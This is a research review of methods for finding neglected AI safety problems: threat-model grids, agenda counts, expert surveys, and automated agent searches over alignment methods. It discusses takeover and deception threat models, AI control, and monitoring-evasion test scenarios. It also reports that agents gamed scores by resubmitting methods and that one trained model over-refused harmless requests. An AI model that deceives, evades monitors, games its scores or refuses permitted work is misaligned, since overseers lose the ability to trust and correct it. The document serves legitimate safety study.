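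A more serious weakness is that respondents rated every value separately. Kilian and colleagues scored each pair by averaging its two ratings. Very fast improvement (45) and an arrival more than 40 years away (43) would therefore score 44 for likelihood whether or not they could happen together. Kilian and colleagues computed correlations between ratings and say that they removed inconsistent pairs, but respondents never judged whether two values were compatible. The study kept 1,120 pairs, more than the table contains, so it must have counted some of them twice.

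A clustering program then sorted the pairs into groups with similar scores. The user chooses the number of groups, and Kilian and colleagues chose four, writing up each as a future. "Balancing Act" is a slow future in which nations turn inward. In "Accelerating Change", technology giants consolidate their power faster than institutions can adapt. In "Shadow Intelligent Networks", many limited AI agents become powerful together. In "Emergence", there is a sudden leap during an arms race.

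Two of the four scenarios were already familiar. The researchers modelled the network future closely on a proposal by Eric Drexler, and "Emergence" resembles the sudden takeover that Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky had described years before. "Accelerating Change" is arguably more original, because it includes combinations that similar scenarios rarely contain, such as good safety standards despite fierce rivalry between states. The scenarios were meant to help people plan for several possible futures, and four memorable stories may do that well. But the researchers examined very little of the space they had defined, so the exercise was limited as a search for overlooked dangers.

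### Six risks in 192 cells

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes six risks along seven dimensions: intent (deliberate or not), competency (whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful), entity (people, AI or both), polarity (one agent or several), linearity (a direct chain of causes or one with feedback), reach (whether the harm spreads beyond those involved) and order (a direct effect or the consequence of another effect). Entity has three values and the others have two, so there are 2⁶ × 3 = 192 configurations.

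The six risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and conflict between states. Chin writes "variable" where a dimension is not specific to a risk. If "variable" means any value is possible, the six risks in the summary table occupy 31 configurations, or 16 percent, and leave 161 blank. The longer descriptions allow more configurations for gradual loss of control, which would raise the number occupied to 40.

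The blanks are very unevenly spread. The six risks occupy only three of the 96 configurations in which someone intends the harm. None of the three involves several AI agents, so all 48 configurations for deliberate harm by groups of agents are empty. Those cells are blank only because the table lists cyberattacks as the work of a single agent. The paper does cover the danger, since Chin cites an experiment in which teams of AI agents exploited unknown software flaws. Similarly, the table lists a biological attack as harming only those involved, although most of its victims would be bystanders.

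Someone who looked only for empty cells would also miss a neglected danger that shares a cell with a familiar one. A chemical attack and a cyberattack by people have the same seven values, although the defences against them are quite different. Chin mentions that AI-enabled surveillance would also have these values.

Chin did not set out to find gaps and says that the list of risks is incomplete, but the dimensions influenced what it includes. AI companies usually test for the first three risks, and Chin added the other three partly because their combinations of values were distinct. The paper also suggests countermeasures for most of the values, such as mapping how agents interact when harm involves several of them. A reader can therefore find countermeasures for a blank cell's separate values, but none specific to their combination.

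### From a missing danger to a research project

A blank cell can be less useful in a table of dangers than in a table of methods, where it marks something nobody has tried. In a table of dangers, it marks only something nobody has described, and describing it may not suggest any research. *Threat Model Literature Review* says it is hard to derive concrete research questions from Carlsmith's account, which is in the fullest cell. Hubinger's account is more helpful because it suggests using interpretability tools early in training, before a system learns to deceive.

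In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah divides a threat model into two parts. The development model describes how people will build powerful AI, and the risk model describes how that AI leads to catastrophe. Researchers need the risk model to find solutions and the development model to make sure those solutions apply to real systems. The table's axes mostly describe the risk model, so a researcher who starts from a blank cell still needs a development model.

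One of the table's authors and a critic discussed what makes a scenario worth working on. The critic thought Christiano's first story more plausible than deliberate deception by a power-seeking AI, because it needs fewer assumptions. The author replied that the story with the fewest assumptions is "doom happens", which is not useful. A detail is worth adding if the scenario still covers much of the probability and the detail gives researchers a way to attack the problem. Deception gives them one, because a system that deceives people must have some knowledge that researchers could try to extract. The author also put the odds at about 20 to 1 that a catastrophe from misalignment would involve explicit deception. The critic expected that training would often produce deceptive habits without explicit reasoning about deception, and that these habits would be harder to detect.

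A new danger also needs its own research only if existing work would not prevent it. In the invented story about purchasing agents, stopping each agent from learning the wrong goal would prevent the disaster, and researchers were already looking for ways to do that because of the power-seeking row. Critics made a similar objection to Critch's story. "Gradual Disempowerment" is harder to dismiss in this way, because the problem would remain even if every system obeyed perfectly. The column missing from the table was therefore probably a better lead than either question mark.

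Instead of listing failures, *AI Neorealism* proposes assuming something close to the worst about what a system has learned and looking for guarantees that hold anyway, for example that the system will shut down within a fixed time. If such a guarantee worked, it would also cover dangers that nobody had thought of. But finding one that holds for a powerful system in unfamiliar conditions is hard.

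Researchers can also turn a grid's combinations into tests. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) builds 20 scenarios, each combining a misaligned motive, a capability that makes harm possible, and a way to evade monitoring. Each scenario has 20 versions with different surface details, for a total of 400 cases. Researchers can run these cases on an existing model and observe its behavior, which they can't quickly do for "Gradual Disempowerment".

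### Answers to the four questions

Other researchers have cited some of these schemes. The research group AI Impacts listed the DeepMind table as a source for *A mapping of claims about AI risk*, and *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) cites both the team's literature review and the study of 15 million futures.

| Case | Did the enumeration name it first? | Did work follow? | Did others use the result? | Did the enumeration cause it? |
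|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's two question marks | Yes, as blanks | No known threat model written to fill them | Others cited the table, but not for its blanks as far as is known | Nothing to explain |
| "Gradual Disempowerment" | No, it fits the row but neither blank | Yes | Yes, it became a research topic | No sign of it |
| "Accelerating Change" | Yes, in part | No known programme | No known use beyond citations of the study | Yes, for the description |
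| The three risks that Chin added | No, others had described them | Yes, one pathway for each | Too early to say | In part, for their inclusion |
| The 400 test cases | Unclear | Yes | Too early to say | Yes, for the design of the tests |

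## Counting which alignment problems have research agendas

DeepMind's team looked for dangers that nobody had described. Another approach is to count how many groups work on each problem that researchers have already described. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third annual survey of the field by Arb Research, a small research consultancy, contains the most detailed count. Arb counts research agendas, each a body of work by one or more groups that share an aim or a method. An agenda can be a closely coordinated project or something as loose as the combined efforts of the hundreds of people who train commercial models to behave well.

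### How Arb made the review

The review covers the year to 30 November 2025. The team collected every preprint with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, and posts from two online forums. This produced more than 3,000 links. A language model filtered and sorted them but systematically left some out, so the team reclassified the filtered links by hand. The final review includes about 800 links under roughly 70 agendas. The team spent only about two hours on each entry, and asked 50 researchers to look over the parts they knew best.

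Arb gave most agendas three labels:

- The problem label names the problems, from a list of 13, that the agenda would help with if it succeeded.
- The approach can be engineering (adjusting what a system produces), behavioural (studying how its outputs depend on its inputs), cognitive (studying the algorithms inside it), or maths and philosophy.
- The target case is how hard the researchers expect alignment to be. In the average case, which Arb also calls optimistic, a system's written reasoning is honest and deception is hard to learn. In the worst case, systems commonly seek power and hide their intentions. The pessimistic case lies in between.

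### Thirteen problems

The 13 problems come from *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023) by the computer scientist David Dalrymple, known online as davidad. He paired each problem with the solution he hoped his own research programme would provide. The page *Orthodox Problems* (2025) on the project's website lists the number of agendas for each problem. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people, and a pivotal process is a course of action that decisively prevents an AI catastrophe.

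| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training misgeneralize to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligence can fool human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence can hack the software that supervises it | 13 |
| Almost any goal gives an AI reasons to seek power and survive | 8 |
| A confined AI might escape | 8 |
| An AI has reasons to resist correction | 6 |
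| Pivotal processes ought to be fair to everyone | 4 |
| People can't bargain as equals with superintelligences | 3 |
| Humanlike minds are not necessarily safe | 3 |
| Someone else will deploy an unsafe system first | 3 |
| Pivotal processes require dangerous capabilities | 1 |
| Pivotal processes require plans too complex to understand | 0 |
| Total | 128 |

An agenda can have more than one problem label. The 70 agendas have 128 labels in total, an average of just under two each, and 79 of those (62 percent) are for the three most common problems.

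These figures count agendas, not people or money. Arb estimates that more than 500 people work on adjusting the behaviour of commercial models, and between 1 and 10 on how stories about AI in the training data affect a model's behaviour. The team also split and merged agendas as it went along, and splitting one in two raises the count without anyone doing more research.

The problems also differ in breadth. Almost any method for training models is relevant to specifying values, but few methods are relevant to bargaining between people and superintelligences. An even spread across the 13 rows would therefore be surprising, and a low count in a narrow row is only weak evidence of neglect.

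Some counts are low because Arb's review excludes policy, security and most research on restraining AI development. Dalrymple proposed a worldwide limit on computing power, enforced by monitoring, to address the danger that someone else will deploy an unsafe system. The review does not cover research on such limits. The three agendas in the row for that danger are defences against poisoned training data, safeguards for models that anyone can download, and AE Studio's search for overlooked ideas, none of which would stop a determined rival from training a dangerous system from scratch.

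### The two nearly empty rows

The rows with one agenda or none concern pivotal processes. The idea is best known from *AGI Ruin* (2022), in which MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that somebody would have to carry out a "pivotal act" to stop others from building AI that destroys the world. He used destroying all the world's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, as a stand-in for an act of roughly the right strength. Critch preferred the term "process" because it leaves room for many people and institutions to bring about the change together.

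The two rows depend on the claims that other people will build AI that kills everyone unless something stops them, and that only a drastic intervention can stop them. The problem in the row with one agenda is that an AI weak enough to be safe could not carry out that intervention. The problem in the row with none is that if an AI were strong enough, people could not understand its plan well enough to check it.

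Anyone who rejects the second claim has little reason to work on either row. They might expect governments to restrict the hardware, or many reasonably safe systems to keep the dangerous ones in check. Critics also argue that one decisive act rarely resolves a complicated situation and that history offers no precedent. Defenders reply that these are general rules of thumb, and that people who relied on them would get no warning if AI turned out to be the exception. Counting agendas cannot settle this disagreement. Arb calls the list "noncanonical" and presents each problem as a challenge or an assumption within one view of the field.

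The row is not really empty, which is a simpler reason not to read too much into the zero. Dalrymple had proposed an answer to the problem of incomprehensible plans. People would check a model of the world and a formal statement of what counts as safe, both of which should be much simpler than the plan. The AI would then have to supply a proof that its plan meets the statement, and a small, trusted program would check the proof. The review lists this line of work as an agenda, Guaranteed-Safe AI, and names Dalrymple among its researchers. Arb Research gave the agenda five problem labels but not this one, though by the reckoning of Dalrymple, who wrote the list of problems, the count should be at least one.

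The problem may still be far from a solution. Replying to comments on his list, Dalrymple said he did not expect existing methods of checking to scale well. He thought the hard part was a framework for modelling the world, and hoped others would come to see it as the hard part of AI safety. His reply is a more useful lead for someone looking for neglected work than a count of zero, because he named a particular piece of research and explained what depends on it.

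Without the pivotal process, each row becomes a question that people are already working on, though few of them would describe their work as part of such a process. The row with no agendas becomes "How can people approve a plan they can't fully understand?" Researchers study this question under other names, for example in work on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge who knows less than they do. The row with one agenda becomes "How can people get useful work out of an AI that is capable enough to be dangerous?" This is close to the aim of AI control, whose researchers look for ways to use a system while assuming it is trying to subvert safety measures. Arb lists 22 papers and posts on control from a single year.

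The reverse is true of the row on fairness, which has four agendas. They include aligning AI with existing human institutions and basing its rules on civic principles. People could pursue both without believing anyone will ever need a pivotal process.

Readers can also check whether a row appears in schemes made by people with other views. DeepMind's table of threat models has a column for goal misgeneralization and another for specification gaming, which Dalrymple cites under the difficulty of specifying values. The table has nothing that corresponds to pivotal processes. The two nearly empty rows are therefore better evidence that researchers disagree about the premise than that they have overlooked a problem. Someone who accepts the premise may still think the rows are badly neglected, but has to defend the premise first.

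### Approach against target case

The approach and target-case labels form a second grid, which Arb adapted from the AI researcher Richard Ngo. The table places 32 agendas in this grid, and none of them has the maths and philosophy label.

| Approach | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Behavioural | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Cognitive | 2 | 3 | 3 |
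| Two approaches combined | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 19 | 8 | 4 |

The remaining agenda, on assistants that learn what their users want, is listed with the target case "varies". The table counts the several ways of adjusting commercial models as one agenda, and listing them separately would make the engineering row larger. Some agendas are missing because they have only one of the two labels. *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), for instance, gives an approach but no target case.

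Most of these agendas target the average case, and two cells in the worst-case column are empty. They may be empty because a worst-case system could deliberately behave well while people are watching, so watching it or correcting its outputs would not reveal the danger. Someone doing a cross-consistency assessment might have ruled out both combinations as unworkable.

That would have been a mistake, because control, the one combined agenda in the worst-case column, uses engineering and behavioural methods. Its researchers work around the difficulty by testing whether their safeguards hold when a model tries to bypass them. There is no sign, though, that a grid led anyone to this approach.

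### How far to trust the labels

Arb describes the problem labels as its "best guess", and researchers do not always agree with them. In *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), Arb said that Alex Altair's research could help with bargaining between people and superintelligences and that it targeted the worst case. Altair disagreed with both labels in a comment and would have called the target case pessimistic. Only three agendas in the 2025 count have the bargaining label, so one such mistake would change that row by a third.

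The omissions matter more in a search for neglected work. In *Methodology*, the team says it tried to include early and hard-to-describe research but generally failed, and that it mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning things people can already write a paper about. The team also used only public information, so the review would probably miss an idea that one person is still working out in private documents, even though such an idea could easily be neglected and valuable.

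The review does help a searcher who finds an apparent gap check whether someone has already tried and failed to fill it. Arb keeps a "graveyard" of inactive agendas and a separate list of those with no public output that year. For most of these agendas, Arb asked the people involved whether it had missed anything.

Arb also tried grouping the papers with software, which might have revealed gaps that depended less on Dalrymple's view of the field. The team reports that the clusters weren't very good and that a language model did no better at revising the list of agendas to fit the papers.

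*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) made clustering more informative by using it alongside human labels. The study narrowed 37,260 abstracts in language research to 281 papers on making AI behave in socially desirable ways. Annotators recorded what each paper was trying to align, and software separately grouped the abstracts by topic. The labels and groups mostly matched. Where they differed, the paper's aim was often vague, or it used a common term in an unusual sense.

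The annotators' most frequent label was "underspecified", which they gave to abstracts that did not clearly state what the research aimed to align. If papers often leave their aim unclear, anyone who counts research by the problem it addresses has to guess, and may leave a row nearly empty by wrongly assigning its papers to other rows.

### Asking experts what is worth doing

Even an accurate count would not show which less crowded problems deserve more work. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to judge this for 105 areas of technical research. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published the results.

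Respondents rated each area they knew on two five-point scales. An area was important if solving its main challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. It was tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied the two averages:

promise = importance × tractability

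The highest possible score is 25. The table shows some of the results, with the number of people who rated each area's importance.

| Area | Raters | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting what larger models will be able to do | 3 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3 | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
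| Monitoring AI agents | 9 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Finding hidden capabilities | 16 | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 |
| Security of systems with several AI agents | 7 | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 |

The exact ranking means little because few people assessed each area. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, of whom 53 took part, and each area got about five assessments on average. If one of the three people who gave forecasting a 5 for importance had given it a 4, its promise score would have been 19.83 and it would have ranked third. The broader pattern is more reliable because it rests on many areas. Practical testing and monitoring scored well, while theories of how neural networks learn scored badly.

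The definitions partly explain this. A theory that needs ten years of work cannot score well on a question about two years and $10 million. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues also list areas that respondents thought were important but hard. Controlling access to models had the largest gap, with 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. The list also includes finding out what a model knows but does not reveal, with 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability. A funder with more money and time might prefer this list to the main one.

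Respondents did not rate how much work each area already gets. The tractability question captures some of this, since $10 million goes further in a field with little funding. But the survey's design makes a neglected area hard to detect. The invitations went mainly to people who had written the papers cited as examples of each area, so the invitations favoured areas with a published literature. O'Brien and colleagues then dropped 29 of the 105 areas because too few people had rated them. Some of those may have received few ratings by chance, but an area with hardly any researchers would have been among the most likely to be dropped.

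All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both scales, which O'Brien and colleagues call a strong signal for funders. The recruitment also weakens this evidence, because people who had chosen to work in these areas were likely to rate at least one of them highly. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check whether respondents favoured their own subjects.

Research on several interacting AI systems ranked particularly high, with three areas in the top 15 and all its areas in the top 30. This supports Critch and Krueger's call for more such work, though the subject was already growing by the time of the survey.

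In its advice on the US government's 2025 plan for AI research, IAPS cited the survey as an argument for funding. No funder is known to have changed its plans because of the survey.

### Two areas called extremely neglected in 2022

An earlier table of research problems, published by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside in June 2022 as part of a series called Pragmatic AI Safety, gave each area one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Like Critch's scores, the dots were the judgement of people active in the field. Hendrycks and Woodside singled out power-averseness and moral decision-making as extremely neglected.

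| Area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability | Researchers in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-averseness | 3 | 3 | 2 | A handful |
| Moral decision-making | 3 | 3 | 2 | A handful |
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 | A new area |
| Automated moral philosophy | 3 | 3 | 1 | None |
| Resistance to deliberate attacks | 3 | 1 | 2 | Many |

All five areas have the maximum score for importance, so they differ only on the other two scores. The areas also had to suit experiments with machine learning, which ruled out neglected problems in pure theory, and they had to avoid making AI more capable in general.

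Power-averseness means training a system not to gain more power than its task requires. Hendrycks and Woodside said they were already working on penalties and limits for power. In 2023 Hendrycks and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, text adventure games that record when an AI player gains power or behaves unethically. But the 2025 review has no agenda called power-averseness. The closest agendas are "mild optimisation", which aims to make systems settle for a good enough result instead of the best one, and theoretical work on when systems will seek power. Arb lists only four papers and posts for mild optimisation. Other researchers test whether models resist being shut down, which measures a related tendency without removing it.

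Power-averseness therefore seems to have remained a small subject. Hendrycks and Woodside anticipated a possible reason when they listed the objection that armies and other organisations would not want to limit their own power, and acknowledged that power-averse systems might be worth less commercially. If that is why few people studied it, the area could still be neglected, but more research alone would not get anyone to use the results.

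Research on moral decision-making grew more. Its nearest successor in the review is an agenda on the values and preferences of language models, with 14 papers and posts and an estimated 30 people. Several of the papers study moral reasoning, for example whether models judge actions by their consequences or by rules. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted systems that could recognise a moral question, weigh the possible actions and choose well, but much of the later work measures the values that models picked up in training. Dönmez and Falenska found comparatively little research on making AI compatible with the values and morals of whole populations, so part of the original gap may remain.

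Hendrycks and Woodside expected honest AI to become less neglected soon because other researchers would readily see its appeal, and they were right. By 2025 Arb counted 11 papers and posts on detecting lies and another nine on extracting knowledge that models conceal. Automated moral philosophy, which nobody was working on in 2022, still has no agenda of its own in the review.

It is hard to credit the table with the growth in any of these areas. Hendrycks's group was already working on moral decision-making when he and Woodside scored it, and Arb Research names him among the people behind the later agenda on model values. The table partly describes work that Hendrycks and Woodside had already decided to do. The rise of chatbots after 2022 also gave many more researchers a reason to study what models value and whether they lie.

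### Inventories from 2026

Newer inventories include information that a count of agendas leaves out. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) classifies problems by why they remain open. Some are open because scientists disagree, and others because AI companies' practices do not fit established risk management. It also identifies who is best placed to work on each problem. Searchers need to know this because running an experiment takes different people from agreeing on a standard.

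MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* and *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* report a study in which 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk. It used the Delphi method, in which experts can revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's. The experts considered two futures, one in which governments and companies carry on as they are and one in which they take practical, affordable precautions. Even with precautions, they put the likelihood of catastrophic harm above 5 percent for all 24 risks, and above 10 percent for some, including dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power. The difference between the estimates for the two futures suggests how much these precautions would reduce the risk. Reducing the remaining risk may take new research, but it could also take money or political will, and the ratings do not show which.

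Governments and companies also take part in such exercises. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has contributors from India's technology ministry, a Chinese government research academy, Alibaba and several American safety organisations. O'Brien and colleagues noted that the first edition, from 2025, described research directions without ranking them.

### Answers to the four questions

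| Case | Did the enumeration name it first? | Did work follow? | Did others use the result? | Did the enumeration cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two nearly empty pivotal rows | No, Yudkowsky and others had described the problems | Related work exists under other names | Yes, for some of that work | No sign that the count did |
| The areas that IAPS's experts rated highest | No, they already had researchers | Yes | Yes | No known case |
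| Power-averseness | No, a few people were already working on it | Some, including a benchmark | To a limited extent | No clear sign, since the same people did part of the work |
| Moral decision-making | No, a few people were already working on it | Yes, about 30 people by 2025 | Yes, mainly other researchers | No clear sign, for the same reason |
| Honest AI | No, research had begun | Yes | Yes, mainly other researchers | No sign of it |
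| Automated moral philosophy | Possibly, as an area with no researchers | No agenda of its own by 2025 | No known use | Nothing to explain |

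## Automated search over alignment methods

Researchers who count agendas or survey experts must still guess which gaps are worth filling. They can guess less with some alignment methods, because a computer can train a small model with the method and measure the result in about an hour. Since 2024, researchers have used language models to propose many such methods and have scored each one automatically, much as drug researchers run a cheap laboratory test on many compounds.

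### The formula behind preference training

The early work searched for a better version of a single formula, the loss function used in preference training. AI companies use preference training, among other methods, to make language models more helpful and less harmful. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The loss function turns each comparison into a number, which is higher the more the model favours the worse answer. Training adjusts the model to lower the average of these numbers, which makes the better answers more likely.

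The standard loss is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023. It compares the model with a frozen copy from before the preference training. Write ρ for how far the model has shifted towards the preferred answer:

ρ = log(new ÷ old probability of the preferred answer) − log(new ÷ old probability of the rejected answer)

DPO loss = log(1 + e^(−βρ))

The constant β controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. At the start of training, ρ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, ρ rises to 1.39 and, with β = 0.05, the loss falls to 0.66. The opposite change would raise the loss to 0.73.

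Researchers had already tried other loss functions. SLiC, for example, uses max(0, 1 − βρ), so training stops widening the gap once the preferred answer is far enough ahead. Almost any function of βρ could serve as a loss, but only a handful had been tested.

### DiscoPOP

Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to find better ones. They showed it several known losses with their scores, then repeated four steps:

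1. GPT-4 wrote a new loss as a short piece of code.
2. A program checked that the code worked. If it failed, GPT-4 saw the error message and tried again.
3. The researchers trained a model of about 7 billion parameters with the new loss and kept all the other settings the same.
4. They scored the model on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions on which GPT-4 grades the answers out of 10, and added the score to GPT-4's next prompt.

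They tested about 100 losses and listed the best seven. The one they chose, DiscoPOP, mixes the DPO loss with an exponential curve:

DiscoPOP loss = (1 − w) × log(1 + e^(−βρ)) + w × e^(−βρ)

The weight w is σ(βρ ÷ 0.05), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weight starts at one half and rises as the model comes to favour the preferred answers.

The improvement was small. DiscoPOP scored 7.916 on MT-Bench, against 7.888 for DPO. Hugging Face's DPO version of the same model scored 7.810, so the gap between the two DPO models was almost three times the gap between DiscoPOP and the first DPO model.

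DiscoPOP ranked sixth of the seven on MT-Bench. Lu and colleagues picked it because it did consistently well on tasks not used in the search. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge model compares answers with GPT-4's, DiscoPOP won 13.21 percent of comparisons and DPO won 11.23 percent, each with a standard error of about one point. An existing loss called KTO won 12.57 percent. Choosing by the search score alone would have selected the loss with the highest MT-Bench score, 7.978, which won only 10.68 percent on AlpacaEval, less than DPO.

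The formula also has an odd dip. With β = 0.05, the value used in the search, the loss is 0.85 at the start but only 0.79 when ρ is −2.5. A model can therefore lower its loss at first by moving towards the rejected answers. Lu and colleagues suspect that a similar dip trapped a model they trained with β = 0.01, which wrote mostly negative film reviews when it should have written positive ones.

Lu and colleagues deliberately let GPT-4 write any code instead of defining a search space, so their search was not an enumeration. The results were still close to what a small morphological box would have contained, because six of the seven losses combine the DPO loss with SLiC or the exponential curve, and the seventh rescales the DPO loss.

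### From formulas to whole methods

Later researchers have changed both the search space and how candidates are tested. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) returns to a defined family of formulas with adjustable parameters. It searches for good parameter values on simulated robots, then applies the winning formula to language models. *AutoPref* (2026) uses a language model to search a defined space of programs for training networks on problems such as route planning. Because each candidate needs a training run, the system screens out badly behaved programs early and trains the rest only briefly.

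Existing preference methods, whichever of these losses they use, adjust a model by gradient descent, in small steps that each lower the loss. *EvoPref* (2026) uses an evolutionary search instead. Even a complete list of losses would not include this option, because it changes how the model is optimized.

The larger change came when AI agents began to choose the data, the loss and the rest of the method themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

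The agents' ideas worked less reliably in new settings. The researchers applied two of them to new problems, and both worked on mathematics but only one worked on coding. When they tried one of the best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise.

### Ten failures with existing tests

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended this approach to problems that alignment researchers already study. The researchers chose ten failures that had benchmarks (standard tests). For each failure, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmark scores, and the researchers hid another test from the agents.

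| Failure | What the model does | What the hidden test used |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Repeated pushback in longer conversations |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request in disguise | A different family of disguises |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in data it reads | An agent that uses tools |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | Text games not used in the search |
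| Deception | Says what it knows to be false under pressure | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Checks of summaries |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | Two-person scenes and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it shouldn't | European data protection rules |
| Reward hacking | Exploits the measure instead of doing the task | Games that set reward against ethics |
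| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Science questions |

A run began with four agents surveying the literature. Five others, based on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results on a forum and a leaderboard. In each round, an agent ranked a few ideas and described the top one in a short paper, which it could not change after seeing the result. A monitor checked the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained a small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored it.

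The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore closes half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. If a method closes 50, 50 and 2 percent of the gap on three benchmarks, the geometric mean is 17 percent, while the ordinary average is 34 percent. If the score on any benchmark fails to improve, the overall score is zero.

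The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, according to Anthropic, which employs some of the researchers and makes the agents. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with at least a year in technical AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

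The comparison is biased toward the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On deception, the agents closed 82 percent of the gap, while the human ideas closed 20 percent on average. But Anthropic says the agents' best method was only 20 percent ahead of the best human idea, and the two had much in common. Both trained the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure.

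### Whether the gains held outside the tests

On the hidden tests, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The gains also held on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues then used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations to provoke misbehaviour and another rates the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The trained models did better in almost every comparison.

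These are good results, but higher benchmark scores did not always make a model safer in the audit. On deception, where lower is better, Petri scored the untrained model 7.5, a model trained with a mid-leaderboard method 5.4, and one trained with the winning method 5.7. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures, so they can't tell whether the apparent levelling off in the safety benefit is real.

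The number of benchmarks a team worked on strongly affected how well its methods generalized. When a team worked on only one prompt injection benchmark, its best method closed 71 percent of the gap there. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, it closed 2 percent and −12 percent, so it made the model worse on one of them. Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark also got almost no average improvement on the tests they hadn't seen.

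Scores for following detailed instructions also fell for all ten winning methods, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly harmed general ability, but their check would miss a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points.

In a separate experiment with larger models, agents worked on ten kinds of harm at once and used Petri to measure progress. The highest-scoring version of one model scored 48, but it had learned to refuse harmless requests too often. The researchers caught this only because they had expected it and added a test for excessive refusal. The best version that passed all the checks scored 22.

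In another early experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The winning solution used only about 2,400 training examples. However, Sonnet was optimising the same kind of audit that produced the score, and the audit covered only ten failures, so the result does not show that such a small dataset could replace the company's normal alignment training.

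A monitor confirmed cheating in only 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that agents more determined to cheat might hide it better.

### Starting from human ideas

Chen and colleagues also tested whether people could help by choosing where the search began. They started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully first but could then abandon it if something else clearly worked better. The two sets of runs reached similar scores.

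This suggests that one more human idea added little to what was already in the literature. It doesn't show that human research was useless, since all the agents had read a survey of published work.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether giving agents different starting ideas would help. On jailbreaks, they ran seven teams that started without a human idea, seven in which all five agents started from the same one, and seven in which each agent started from a different one. The teams without a human idea did slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error.

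The five different ideas made the search more varied only briefly. The researchers sorted the methods into eight families and measured variety by entropy, which would be 3 bits if the agents used all the families equally. Teams with five ideas began at 1.9 bits and teams with a shared idea at 1.5. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and all the teams ended near 0.4 bits, which is about the entropy of ten methods from one family and one from another.

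In the earlier study, Wen and colleagues found that giving agents different starting directions did help. Nine agents that each received a broad direction improved faster and ended with a higher score than nine that received none. They also kept trying different kinds of methods for longer. But when Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the search did much worse, because many ideas that sounded sensible did not work.

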